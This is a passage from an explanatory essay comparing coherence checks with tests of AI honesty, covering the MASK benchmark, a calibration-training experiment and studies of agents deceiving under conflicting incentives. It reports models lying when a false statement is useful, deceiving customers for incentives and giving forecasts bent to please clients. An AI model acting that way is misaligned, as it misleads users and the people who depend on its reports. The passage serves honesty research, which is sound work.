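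Developers can't see what a model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a training objective based only on behavior can't directly reward the answers a model believes. Such an objective can reward true answers, which gives the model a reason to say what it thinks is most likely true. The paper compares this to rewarding a football referee for every call that a perfect video review confirms. The referee does best by making the call they believe is right, even though some calls will be wrong. Rewarding coherence doesn't give a model the same reason to be honest, since an insincere set of probabilities can be as coherent as a sincere one.

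In a small example from Cacioli, a model learned to match its targets without learning to assess its answers. He asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His original plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so most targets were 95%. The trained model stated very high confidence on 98% of new questions, and that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

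When he trained on all 2,000 questions, the score for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But the model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%, so the training had changed its answers as well as its confidence.

### Comparison with tests of honesty under pressure

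The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues tests whether models lie when a false statement would be useful. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt creates pressure to misstate the fact, for instance by asking the model to write a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and yes-or-no facts get two further indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

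The ten models in their main list, all now old, lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but also to lie more (the rank correlations with computing power were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty). The researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 84% of the clear cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a later study that used the same method and also found that greater scale did not guarantee honesty.

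Unlike a coherence check, this design uses pressure to give the model a reason to say something false, and neutral answers to identify which of two conflicting statements to treat as the belief. When a model's neutral answers conflict with each other, MASK records that it has no belief and doesn't count a lie, whereas a coherence check would flag the conflict as a failure. By the standard of Ren and colleagues, many coherence failures would therefore be reasons to withhold judgment about honesty.

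Coherence checks can cover questions that MASK can't. MASK requires a definite belief that a statement can contradict, so it works for the poverty rate in 2020 but not for inflation in 2027. A forecast of 2.0% doesn't contradict a distribution that runs from 0% to 5%, even if the model gave that forecast to please a client. Detecting this bias would require comparing the forecast with the distribution under different motives.

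*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a successor to MASK, tests tool-using agents in eight areas of customer service. It first verifies that the model knows the relevant fact, then gives it an incentive to deceive. Models differed substantially in how often they deceived, which was distinct from how well they could deceive when told to. A coherence check can't separate the two, because a model that never misleads anyone and one that misleads skillfully could both pass.

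Researchers can also change a model's honesty score by adjusting its activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used this method to raise Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK from 54% to as much as 81%. The gains were smaller on questions about statistics, the part of MASK closest to numerical forecasting.

Like the coherence check, MASK cannot detect dishonesty when a model is consistent. If training led a model to give the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK would treat that answer as the model's belief and classify it as inaccurate rather than dishonest.
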